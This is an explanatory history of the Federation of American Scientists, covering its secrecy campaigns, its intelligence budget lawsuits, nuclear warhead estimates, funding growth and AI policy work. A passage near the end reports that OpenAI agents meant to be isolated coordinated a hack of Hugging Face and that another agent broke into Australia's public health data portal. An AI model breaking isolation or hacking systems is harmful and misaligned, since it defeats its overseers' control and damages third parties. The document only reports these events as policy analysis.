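FAS had worried about government secrecy, Aftergood's subject, since its first campaign. In 1945 the scientists objected that voters could not judge an atomic energy commission that classified its own decisions. Within a few years they also objected to how the government decided who could hold a security clearance, which a person needs to see classified information. Losing a clearance could end a physicist's career, and officials often gave no reason for revoking one.

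### Clearances and the FBI files

By 1950 roughly a tenth of American scientists and engineers had to make loyalty pledges to keep their clearances, according to the Nuclear Museum. The best-known target was Condon, who by then directed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities, led by J. Parnell Thomas, who had tried to stall the McMahon bill, called Condon a weak link in atomic security.

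FAS sent a questionnaire to scientists around the country to find out how common problems with security clearances were. It also asked them how much classified work they did. Many officials thought this question broke the security laws because the answers would reveal who was doing secret work, and they wrote to one another at length about what to do.

Their letters are in FBI files that the historian Jessica Wang and others obtained through Freedom of Information Act requests. Wang drew on such files for her book *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) and later gave her FAS folders to the organisation. A writer for FAS who went through the folders expected the FBI to have made wild accusations, but found that other people had made them.

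Informants reported on FAS meetings, probably with little difficulty, because FAS kept nothing secret. A Navy research office in San Francisco sent one of its scientists, apparently against his wishes, to join the local chapter and report back. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, seems to have complained that the Navy was intruding on his agency's work, since the files contain a reassuring letter to him from the head of naval intelligence. Another informer described a group of scientists at Condon's bureau as at least "on the fringe of pinkishness".

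Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed in the FAS newsletter that "the organization opposed the U.S. Government" on several atomic questions. He asked whether the Attorney General had ever considered FAS for his list of subversive organisations. Government employees who belonged to a listed group could expect a loyalty investigation. In outlining a reply, the FBI noted that its own inquiry had not shown that communists controlled FAS or that the group's positions favoured their cause.

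The FAS writer concluded, not very seriously, that the FBI had been a friend defending FAS from slander. That is generous, since the FBI had investigated a lawful organisation and kept reports on its meetings. But the finding does mean that Libby's suspicion rested only on disagreement with government policy. After the government revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, FAS issued two short statements on how to protect both employees' rights and national security, as Aftergood (2006) recounts in *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)*. FAS also says that the government eventually accepted many of its recommendations on clearances, but does not name them.

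Stone later discovered a secret CIA programme to open American mail and helped to end it, according to Aftergood's obituary of him in Secrecy News (2017). The CIA opened letters between the United States and the Soviet Union from the 1950s until 1973. Aftergood owed Stone his job and pointed readers to Stone's memoir for the story, so the obituary is not independent evidence of how much Stone did to end the programme.

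### The Project on Government Secrecy

Aftergood had trained as an engineer and came to FAS through his work on nuclear power in space. In the 1980s, while at a Los Angeles advocacy group, he sent NASA detailed criticisms of its plan to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter with plutonium on board. The project manager spent several hours going through them with him. Aftergood changed his mind and spoke in favour of the launch, which caused friction with some of his colleagues. Near the end of his time at FAS, he wrote in *Making Up My Mind, and Then Changing It* (2021) that he was most effective when he could argue that openness was in everyone's interests, including those of the people keeping the secrets.

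Aftergood ran the FAS Project on Government Secrecy from 1991 to 2021. Stone suggested that he write a regular newsletter, as I. F. Stone had done. He began with the *Secrecy & Government Bulletin* and replaced it in 2000 with *Secrecy News*, which combined original reporting with access to the official documents. Aftergood rarely obtained classified documents, and when he did, Stone did not let him release them until the agency concerned had a chance to argue for keeping them secret.

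Some of the most widely used documents Aftergood posted were unclassified but hard to get. The Congressional Research Service writes clear reports for members of Congress on a wide range of subjects, but Congress refused to put them online for the public. Aftergood collected them and posted them on the FAS website for years. Congress gave in after a long campaign by several groups, and the service now publishes its own reports. In the late 1990s, Aftergood also collected the minutes of the State Department's historical advisory committee from a department reading room and posted them. This caused some dismay at first, but the committee later began publishing its minutes itself.

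Both cases succeeded because officials could see that publication did no harm. Aftergood also supported having all classification expire after 40 or 50 years, without officials deciding each case, but he wrote in 2021 that the proposal had gained no traction.

### The intelligence budget case

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a government record and sue if an agency refuses. The agency must then show that the record falls under one of nine exemptions. One covers properly classified information, and another covers information that a different law protects, such as intelligence sources and methods.

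In 1991 Aftergood used the Act to ask the CIA for the total Congress had appropriated for intelligence that year, a figure the government had kept secret since the Second World War. The CIA refused, citing both exemptions. In 1995, on appeal, it conceded that the total did not reveal sources and methods, but it still held that the figure was classified.

In 1996, a commission set up by Congress unanimously recommended publishing the total, and President Clinton's CIA director announced that the President was persuaded that disclosure "will not, in itself, harm intelligence activities", as FAS's lawyer, Kate Martin, recorded in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Summary Judgment* (1999). But Clinton left the release to Congress, which did not publish the number. Aftergood asked for the 1997 figure. In his sworn *Declaration of Plaintiff Steven Aftergood*, he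 says that the CIA again cited both exemptions, then apologised in January 1997 for repeating the one it had already given up.

Aftergood sued the CIA on 19 May 1997. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Aftergood v. CIA* (1997) shows that the CIA twice got more time to file its defence. In its second request, it asked for an extension to 15 October so that it could either file or "make a disclosure" that would end the case. On that day George Tenet, the new director, announced in the CIA's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget* (1997) that the total intelligence budget was $26.6 billion. The parties settled, and the court dismissed the case on 12 December without ruling on whether the figure had to be public.

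FAS (1997) claimed that only a lawsuit could have achieved this, but the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Intelligence Spending* (2007) that Tenet "took the initiative" and that legal efforts had been unsuccessful. Tenet's statement supports FAS on the 1997 release. He said that the President would have preferred to act together with Congress, but that the circumstances of the lawsuit ruled this out. Clinton's position surely helped too, because the CIA would have had to tell a judge that the disclosure was dangerous when the President considered it harmless.

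The CIA released the 1998 figure, $26.7 billion, after Aftergood threatened to sue again, but it opposed releasing the 1999 figure. Tenet argued that changes from year to year would show foreign governments how the United States rated its own intelligence, help them match spending to particular programmes, and free their analysts for other work. Martin replied that Tenet had already revealed such a change by publishing figures for two consecutive years. Aftergood compared NASA's budget with its launches over twenty years and found no direct correlation. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the budget rose while launches fell to zero. The CIA had submitted a budget analysis by Aftergood's colleague Pike as an example of work that disclosure would help. Pike said he had tried and failed to use the two published totals to find where the money was hidden.

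These were good arguments, but FAS lost. Judge Thomas Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in his *Memorandum Opinion* of 12 November 1999 that the law did not require the CIA to prove harm, only to explain with reasonable specificity why it expected some. He saw the two earlier releases as signs of Tenet's careful judgment, and accepted that a third in a row would tell adversaries too much about trends. On this reasoning, the CIA might well have won in 1997 if it had fought.

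Aftergood then sued for budgets going back to 1947. After several years of filings, which FAS has kept online, he obtained the CIA's budget only for 1963. In 2006 he won a separate suit for unclassified budget records of the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency, according to FAS's *Director, Government Secrecy Project*.

A 2007 law required yearly publication of the intelligence budget total, after the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended declassifying it, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The first figure under the law was $43.5 billion. In *DNI Discloses National Intelligence Program Budget* (2007), FAS contrasted this disclosure with Tenet's sworn statement of 2003 that revealing the total would cause "serious damage", and asked what else officials were wrongly withholding. Officials have published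 the figure every year since, which casts doubt on Tenet's warning. For the 2025 fiscal year it was $73.3 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). This figure covers only the national programme, whereas the 1997 total also included military intelligence, so comparing the two does not measure growth.

FAS can fairly claim credit for the first disclosure. Its role in the permanent change is less certain, although the two figures it obtained gave supporters of the change a precedent.

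### How the Nuclear Information Project counts warheads

Aftergood mostly tried to make governments release information, while the Nuclear Information Project, directed by Hans Kristensen, works out what they have not released. Its estimates appear on the FAS website and in the Nuclear Notebook, a column that has run in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists since 1987, long before FAS took charge of the work. Kristensen and his colleague Matt Korda also write the annual chapter on nuclear forces for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The SIPRI and FAS figures therefore come largely from the same people, though news reports sometimes cite the two organizations as if they were separate sources.

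In *World nuclear forces* (2026), Kristensen and Korda say they rely mainly on two kinds of evidence, one of which is a country's missiles, submarines and bombers and the number of warheads each can carry. Budget documents, official statements, treaty declarations and satellite images all help establish these details. In 2021, for example, Korda and Kristensen used commercial satellite images to find a field of missile silos under construction near Hami, in western China. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields.

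The other kind of evidence is how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has probably made, which limits how many warheads it could have built. Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but its aircraft and missiles, along with US intelligence estimates, suggest it has about 90. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads, but the project thinks it has assembled about 60.

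For the United States the analysts can start from an official count. The government declared 3,748 warheads in its military stockpile as of September 2023, and they subtract those it has probably retired since. For the start of 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues give these estimates in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), which they have since updated:

| Country | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
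|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The number of nuclear warheads available for use is rising, even as the world total falls, which it does only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old warheads.

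The totals look more precise than they are because they add rough estimates to better ones. Russia's total is the most uncertain in absolute terms. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than the project's estimate, a difference larger than India's entire arsenal. He counted 2,600 of the 4,600 warheads as strategic, or intended for long-range forces, which almost matches the project's figure. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about short-range weapons, which Russia says it keeps in central storage. The number of retired Russian warheads is also uncertain, because the project can only say that Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 a year. China's future stockpile depends on how many silos it fills and how many warheads each missile will carry.

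The American commander's figure is also an estimate, so it does not settle who is right about Russia. The project's accuracy can be better tested against the American stockpile, which it estimated before the government began regular disclosure. Early in 2009 Kristensen and Robert Norris put that stockpile at about 5,200. The government announced in 2010 that it had been 5,113 in September 2009, so the estimate was less than 2 per cent too high, and some of that gap may reflect the difference in dates. The project has also done well on one trend. In 2020 Strategic Command expected Russia's stockpile to grow significantly, mainly in short-range weapons. Kristensen and Korda saw no public evidence of this, and in March 2026 the State Department reported no sign of a large-scale increase. These checks are of little use in judging the estimates for Israel and North Korea, which have never published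 a count.

The estimates are getting harder to make. Britain stopped publishing its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop disclosing its numbers too. In 2023, Russia and the United States stopped exchanging public data under New START, their last treaty limiting long-range weapons, which expired in February 2026.

### Whether publication helps attackers

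The scientists' 1945 argument that there was no atomic secret to keep does not extend to the floor plan of an intelligence building. In Government Executive's *Energy pulls sensitive nuclear information from the Web* (2001), Aftergood admitted that publishing a weakness can make it worse or can "help mobilize the forces needed to remedy the vulnerability", and that it is hard to know which will happen in a particular case.

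Wolf (2001) reported in *Secrecy Foe Joins U.S. Move to Scrub Data on Web* that FAS had taken down about 200 of its estimated half a million web pages after 11 September 2001. Some showed the location and layout of US intelligence facilities, and others described the operating characteristics of warships and how to load and unload certain ships. FAS said it had acted on its own initiative, and Aftergood expected to restore most of the material eventually. Pike, who had left FAS to found GlobalSecurity.org, scoffed at the removals, saying that the Soviets had tried hiding street maps and phone books and that it had "destroyed their society".

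Aftergood seems to have made these decisions by judgment, not under a published rule. The closest thing to one came the following spring in *Making Sense of Information Restrictions After September 11* (Aftergood and Kelly, 2002), where he and Henry Kelly, FAS's president, proposed three questions for the government to ask before withholding unclassified information. It would ask whether the information was already public; whether there was specific reason to think terrorists could use it, and whether it also had beneficial uses; and whether there was specific reason for the public to know it. Detailed instructions for milling anthrax spores would fail the test, but a document would not fail just for having "anthrax" in its title. Aftergood and Kelly also wanted an independent panel to hear appeals, because an agency might call information sensitive to hide its own mistakes.

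FAS's own removals fit these principles badly. Under the first question, officials had no valid reason to withhold anything already in the public domain. Yet Aftergood said of the pages FAS had removed that, although terrorists might find such information in libraries or on other websites, this did not justify making it easy to get. "Let them work for it," he told the Associated Press, in HeraldNet's *Sensitive data plucked off Web*. His view is sensible, since ease of access affects who uses information, but it relies on the same distinction between paper and web documents that he and Kelly criticised the government for making without guidelines.

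FAS continued to decide case by case what to publish. In 2006 it said that it did not publish detailed blueprints of working nuclear weapons, even though some were in the public domain (FAS's *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*). It took down an unclassified report on anti-missile technology after the Department of Homeland Security sent a warning letter, and Aftergood called absolute disclosure "a ridiculous position to hold" in The New York Sun's *Watchdog Group Removes Anti-Missile Report From Site*. A cached copy was still online that afternoon. In June 2009 Aftergood removed a government list of American nuclear sites compiled for international inspectors, after news coverage portrayed FAS as giving terrorists a "roadmap", according to *FAS Removes Nuke List Doc After News Fit*.

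Aftergood and Kelly's strongest reply to the objection is that secrecy also harms security, because environmental hazards and defective products tend to get fixed only after people complain publicly. This is a better argument for publishing evidence of a danger than for publishing a building's layout, and FAS roughly followed this distinction in deciding what to remove.

### The end of the secrecy project

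The last issues of *Secrecy News* date from October 2021. Early the next year, Free Government Information reported in *Aftergood discontinues SecrecyNews* (2022) that Aftergood had ended the programme but had not retired and was "in transition". Neither he nor FAS appears to have given a public reason. In his July 2021 essay, he worried that Americans were losing a shared view of what was true, which made "conventional advocacy quite difficult", but he did not say that he planned to stop. FAS now describes the project in the past tense. The *Secrecy News* archive is still online, along with many of the court filings from the budget cases.

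## The turn to emerging technology and AI since 2000

Henry Kelly, who had been a science policy adviser in the Clinton administration, succeeded Stone in 2000. Before that he was a senior scientist at the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until Congress closed it in 1995. Kelly kept the work on nuclear weapons and secrecy but also took FAS into largely unrelated subjects. Its Learning Technologies Program built prototypes of educational games. In the best known, *Immune Attack*, high school students pilot a tiny drone through the bloodstream and fight microscopic invaders.

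Biosecurity was closer to FAS's work on nuclear weapons. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a molecular biologist, helped found an FAS working group on biological and chemical weapons before the anthrax letters of 2001. A later FAS programme also covered accidents and natural outbreaks. In *Transforming American Biosecurity* (FAS, 2026), Sam Weiss Evans argues that no US government body has the main job of detecting and preventing biological threats. After each scare, he writes, officials hand the new duties to whichever agency is most convenient. He sets out seven requirements for a single agency to replace this arrangement.

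Charles Ferguson, a physicist and nuclear specialist, was president from 2010 to 2017, when FAS was small and often short of money. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, show revenue of $1.1 million to $2.5 million a year from 2011 to 2017, with losses in three of those seven years. In the last of them, nearly half the revenue came from selling assets.

The same filings show that ten of the sixteen board members left in September 2015, among them the nuclear scholar Scott Sagan and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. FAS's own history leaves this out. The six who stayed included the investor Peter Thiel and the chairman, Gilman Louie, who had made his career in video games and then venture capital. In October 2026 FAS announced that Louie, chairman since 2009, would become chair emeritus, but he remains chairman until the end of the year. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance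 Philanthropy, becomes interim chair in January 2027.

Ali Nouri, a molecular biologist, followed Ferguson as president. His pay in the filings suggests that he arrived partway through 2018. Dan Correa took over as chief executive in the year ending June 2021.

### The Day One Project

FAS dates its "new era of policy entrepreneurship" to 2018. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) defines this as giving experts "the tools, guidance, and networks" to shape policies and work directly with policymakers on them. An expert who knows what is wrong with a government programme often does not know which official could change it or what that official would need to do so. FAS supplies that knowledge and edits the resulting proposal into a short memo.

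The Day One Project aimed to have proposals ready for whoever won the 2020 presidential election to act on from the first day. Dan Correa founded it at FAS in 2019, according to Institute for Progress' *Dan Correa*, a profile by a think tank on whose board he sits. It was therefore part of FAS from the start, although some press reports described it as a separate body that later merged with FAS. Correa had previously led a project at Stanford that recruited experts to write similar proposals, so he seems to have brought the method with him. InfluenceWatch's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, a profile by a conservative research group, gives the launch date as 23 January 2020, counts more than 20 funders, and describes the project mainly as an effort to fill important science and technology jobs in the executive branch.

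The US Digital Corps is an example of a proposal that became policy. Nick Sinai, a former US deputy chief technology officer, had a friend who ran technology at a large federal agency. The friend blamed many failures in public services on the fact that only 3 per cent of the federal technology workforce was under 30. Sinai wrote a Day One memo with Chris Kuang, a former student of his who had co-founded a group that encouraged young programmers to enter public service. *The Digital Corps* (Sinai and Kuang, 2020), published that December, proposed a two-year government fellowship for young technologists that could recruit thousands a year.

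The Biden administration announced the Digital Corps in 2021 and put the General Services Administration in charge. *Preparing to Welcome the 2022 U.S. Digital Corps* (Martorana 2022) reported that more than 1,000 people applied in one week for about 30 places. The programme outlasted that administration. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang 2026) reported that 71 fellows graduated in the summer of 2026 and that 87 per cent of them were staying in full-time government jobs. The programme has been a success, though it is far smaller than the memo envisaged.

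It is less clear how much credit FAS deserves. ITPro's *White House launches tech fellowship program to tackle key issues* said the idea came from the Day One Project. But in Belfer Center's *US Digital Corps Expands Government Expertise*, Sinai describes working on it with Biden's policy committees, transition officials, new appointees and long-serving civil servants. He says he "also published the idea publicly" through Day One, and he promoted it at other think tanks and in the trade press. The memo gave officials a text to work from, but Sinai already knew many of the people who could act on it. His case is therefore weak evidence that FAS can achieve its larger ambition of opening policymaking to people without such connections.

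### Twenty times the money

FAS grew very quickly after the Day One Project began. The filings, for years ending in June, show the following:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Wages, excluding executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | $0.3 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | $2.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 2022 | $28.9 million | $8.4 million | $3.4 million |
| 2024 | $29.4 million | $27.2 million | $10.1 million |

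Spending is a better guide than revenue to the size of FAS, because revenue fluctuates with large grants. In 2023 revenue fell to $11.5 million and FAS ran a loss of nearly $7 million. Even spending may overstate the growth of FAS's own policy work, since FAS also offers fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and manages money for other people's projects. FAS had about a dozen staff in 1995, and by July 2026 its staff had grown large enough to ratify a first union contract.

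The growth strained FAS's administration. An audit for the year ending in June 2024 found a material weakness in its internal controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that FAS might fail to prevent or correct a breach of the rules it had to follow.

FAS's funders also changed. Between 1984 and 2017 the MacArthur Foundation gave FAS about $10.6 million, much of it for work on peace and nuclear weapons. The Walton Family Foundation gave $18.4 million between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable, which compiles grants from tax filings. The next largest donors from 2020 to 2024 were the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, with $4.8 million, and the New Venture Fund, with $4 million. Federal awards now fund some of the work too, with FAS spending $4.2 million from them in its 2024 financial year and $7.2 million in 2025, according to audit data copied by ProcurementExpress.

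### When the AI work began

FAS took up AI late in this expansion. According to Charity Navigator, it listed its priorities for the year to June 2024 as nuclear weapons, energy, climate and environment, environmental justice, entrepreneurship, education and science policy. FAS had published individual proposals on AI, but it seems to have begun sustained work on AI risk only around November 2024, when it started an eighteen-month project with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. An AI safety fellowship followed in January 2025.

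The six fellows in that first group each worked part-time for six months and published memos in June 2025. One memo called for a way to assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Another proposed a national centre to test advanced AI and coordinate the response to emergencies.

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on a plan for AI, and FAS sent in recommendations. When the AI Action Plan came out that summer, FAS wrote that a proposed toolbox to help agencies buy AI "closely mirrors our recommendation". It also saw its ideas in the plan's support for scientific datasets and for focused research organisations. These are temporary teams set up to solve one well-defined scientific problem, and FAS had published on them since 2020. The claims of similarity are FAS's own, and because anyone could send in suggestions, a resemblance does not show who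 persuaded the White House. FAS also criticised the plan for discouraging state regulation and for removing references to diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk.

### The AI x Global Risk Nexus Project

The project with the Future of Life Institute examined how AI affects existing dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* lists the project's workshop memos. The first, in June 2025, dealt with nuclear command and control, a subject FAS already knew well. Others covered biology, cyber attacks, military uses and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. More than 300 people attended the workshops, including government officials and staff of AI companies.

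The final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), divides opinion about AI into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped and worries about fraud, bad investments and systems that do not work. The "normal technology" camp expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, through institutions that make mistakes with it. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that act for themselves and may escape control. FAS does not choose between the last two and recommends policies that would be useful in either case.

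It analyses the risks with a formula from national security planning: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat means who might do harm and what they can do, vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence means the damage that would follow. Because the terms multiply, the risk would more than triple if AI raised each of them by half. The formula also implies that a government unable to slow AI development can still lower the risk by fixing weak systems or preparing for attacks.

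FAS admits that this is not a precise model. The three terms have no units and are not independent. In the most important example, which the report itself gives, poor human supervision of a powerful AI system is a weakness that could turn the system into a threat. The formula is therefore least useful for loss of control, the danger that most worries the autonomous power camp.

The report's main finding is that AI "is not currently creating entirely new categories of harm" but is making existing harms easier and faster to cause. AI could help someone choose and modify a pathogen, although laboratory skill and materials remain serious obstacles. It is unlikely to help terrorists build advanced nuclear weapons soon, but it could help them plan an attack with a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. Cyber attacks on power grids, banks or hospitals are perhaps the most immediate route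 to a disaster. The report's top recommendation for governments is technical expertise, so that agencies can check what AI companies tell them. It also recommends better testing, tighter security for the most capable models, human control of high-risk military uses, early access to new tools for defenders, and plans for when prevention fails.

Most of this is sensible, but it synthesizes workshops and published research. Nobody can check it against a later disclosure the way outsiders could check FAS's estimate of the American nuclear stockpile.

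*AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk*, an essay by Angela Kellett that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published on 21 August 2026, repeats the main finding for a general audience. Kellett, who works on communications at FAS and started out in nuclear nonproliferation, writes that AI changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". The term "existential risk" had always made her think first of nuclear weapons, and the project led her to think more about how different dangers affect one another.

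Events in 2026 make that finding look incomplete. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), published two months after the essay, Clara Langevin describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, coordinated a large hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. Although hacking is an old danger, no human attacker chose these targets, which is closer to what the autonomous power camp had predicted.

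FAS launched the report on 20 May 2026 at a gala where award recipients included Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) praised Blackburn for removing a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. FAS had also opposed such a block.

### Who should check the AI companies

FAS's most specific recent AI proposal is about auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh point out that carmakers do not grade their own crash tests and drug companies cannot certify their own drugs. AI developers, by contrast, either test their own models or choose the firm that does, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

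Garcia and Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign one to each audit, so that developers could not choose their own auditors. Fees from developers who opted in would fund the system. The government would oversee the auditors but not do the audits itself, partly because Garcia and Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert.

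Assigning auditors deals directly with the conflict of interest, but because the fee is opt-in, a developer that expected a bad result could stay out and keep hiring its own auditors. Garcia and Singh also overstate the problem when they write that safety claims "rely entirely" on companies and the vendors they choose. A 2026 executive order set up classified government tests of AI models' hacking abilities, though these are also voluntary.

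Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a different remedy for the same conflict of interest. It would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they judged the risk badly. In 2026 Virginia ordered a study of licensed private verifiers and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a group that campaigns for the idea. Congress has not adopted the clearinghouse.

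Another FAS memo examines the executive order itself. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, both helps set the classified tests and decides which models meet the threshold. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests, for roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models. FAS's founders had made a similar objection to the May-Johnson bill.

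FAS is meanwhile training more people to write such memos. More than 3,700 people applied to its fellowship programme in 2026, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Under the terms in FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, fellows receive $5,000 for about five hours of work a week from 30 September 2026 to the end of February 2027, or roughly 100 hours in total. Each fellow must write a memo and a strategy for getting officials to adopt it. FAS especially wants people with limited policy experience, so this programme fits its aim of widening access better than the Digital Corps did. The fellows will present their memos in February 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

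### Why FAS changed

Correa has said the expansion remains "loyal to the founding vision" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Announces Additions to Leadership Team*). This claim has some merit, because the founders wanted to promote science and protect scientists' freedom as well as control the bomb, and FAS says it helped create the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. But the founding aims were the same in 1970 and in 2010, so they cannot explain why FAS changed when it did.

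Changes in leadership explain the timing much better. Kelly broadened the work soon after he arrived, and most of the old board left in 2015. Nouri came in 2018, which FAS considers the start of its new era, and Correa started the Day One Project in 2019 with a method he had already used at Stanford.

Funders probably decided which subjects the new work covered and how large it grew. Many of their grants are for particular projects. The Packard Foundation paid for an index that tracks changes in federal datasets, and the Hewlett Foundation paid for "A New Vision for the Climate Regulatory State". The clearest case in AI is the Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Converging Risks* and its workshops. The institute's own *AI Convergence* makes the same argument, that AI can amplify nuclear, biological and cyber dangers. The institute very likely influenced FAS's choice of subject. There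 is less evidence that it dictated the conclusions, since *Converging Risks* treats the view that AI is a normal technology as seriously as the fear of losing control of it.

FAS prefers to explain its turn to emerging technology by pointing to demand in Washington. Stephenson and colleagues write that many officials want to act on AI but lack the time, staff and technical knowledge. FAS has an interest in saying so, but the need is real, and Congress made it worse by closing Kelly's old office. But the office closed more than twenty years before the Day One Project, so demand alone does not explain the change of 2018. It helps explain why FAS added AI in 2024 and 2025, when governments were looking for advice on it.

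### A new organisation under an old name

There is a good case that the present FAS shares little with the old one except its name. Its spending in 2024 was 22 times what it had been in 2018, most of the money came from new donors, and much of it paid for work on subjects such as education and climate. The secrecy project has ended. In 1946 the Federation's authority came from the Manhattan Project scientists it represented, and its founders elected their leaders and sent them to Washington. FAS now lends its name and contacts to experts it selects, and its Day One memos carry a notice that the views are the authors' own.

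FAS had already become a different organisation once, when Stone ended the federation of local chapters long before Correa arrived. The arsenal estimates have continued through the later changes, and *Converging Risks* acknowledges help from the people who make them. The method is not entirely new either. The scientists of 1946 also had most success when they took a specific text to someone who could change it, as Hogness did with Vandenberg's amendment.

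That reply establishes a line of descent, but the two organisations still differ. The nuclear programme, the main part of FAS that a member from the 1980s would recognise, is now a small part of the organisation. Hogness and his colleagues had first-hand knowledge of the weapon they wanted to control. Most people with comparable knowledge of the most advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so FAS has to invite them to its workshops.
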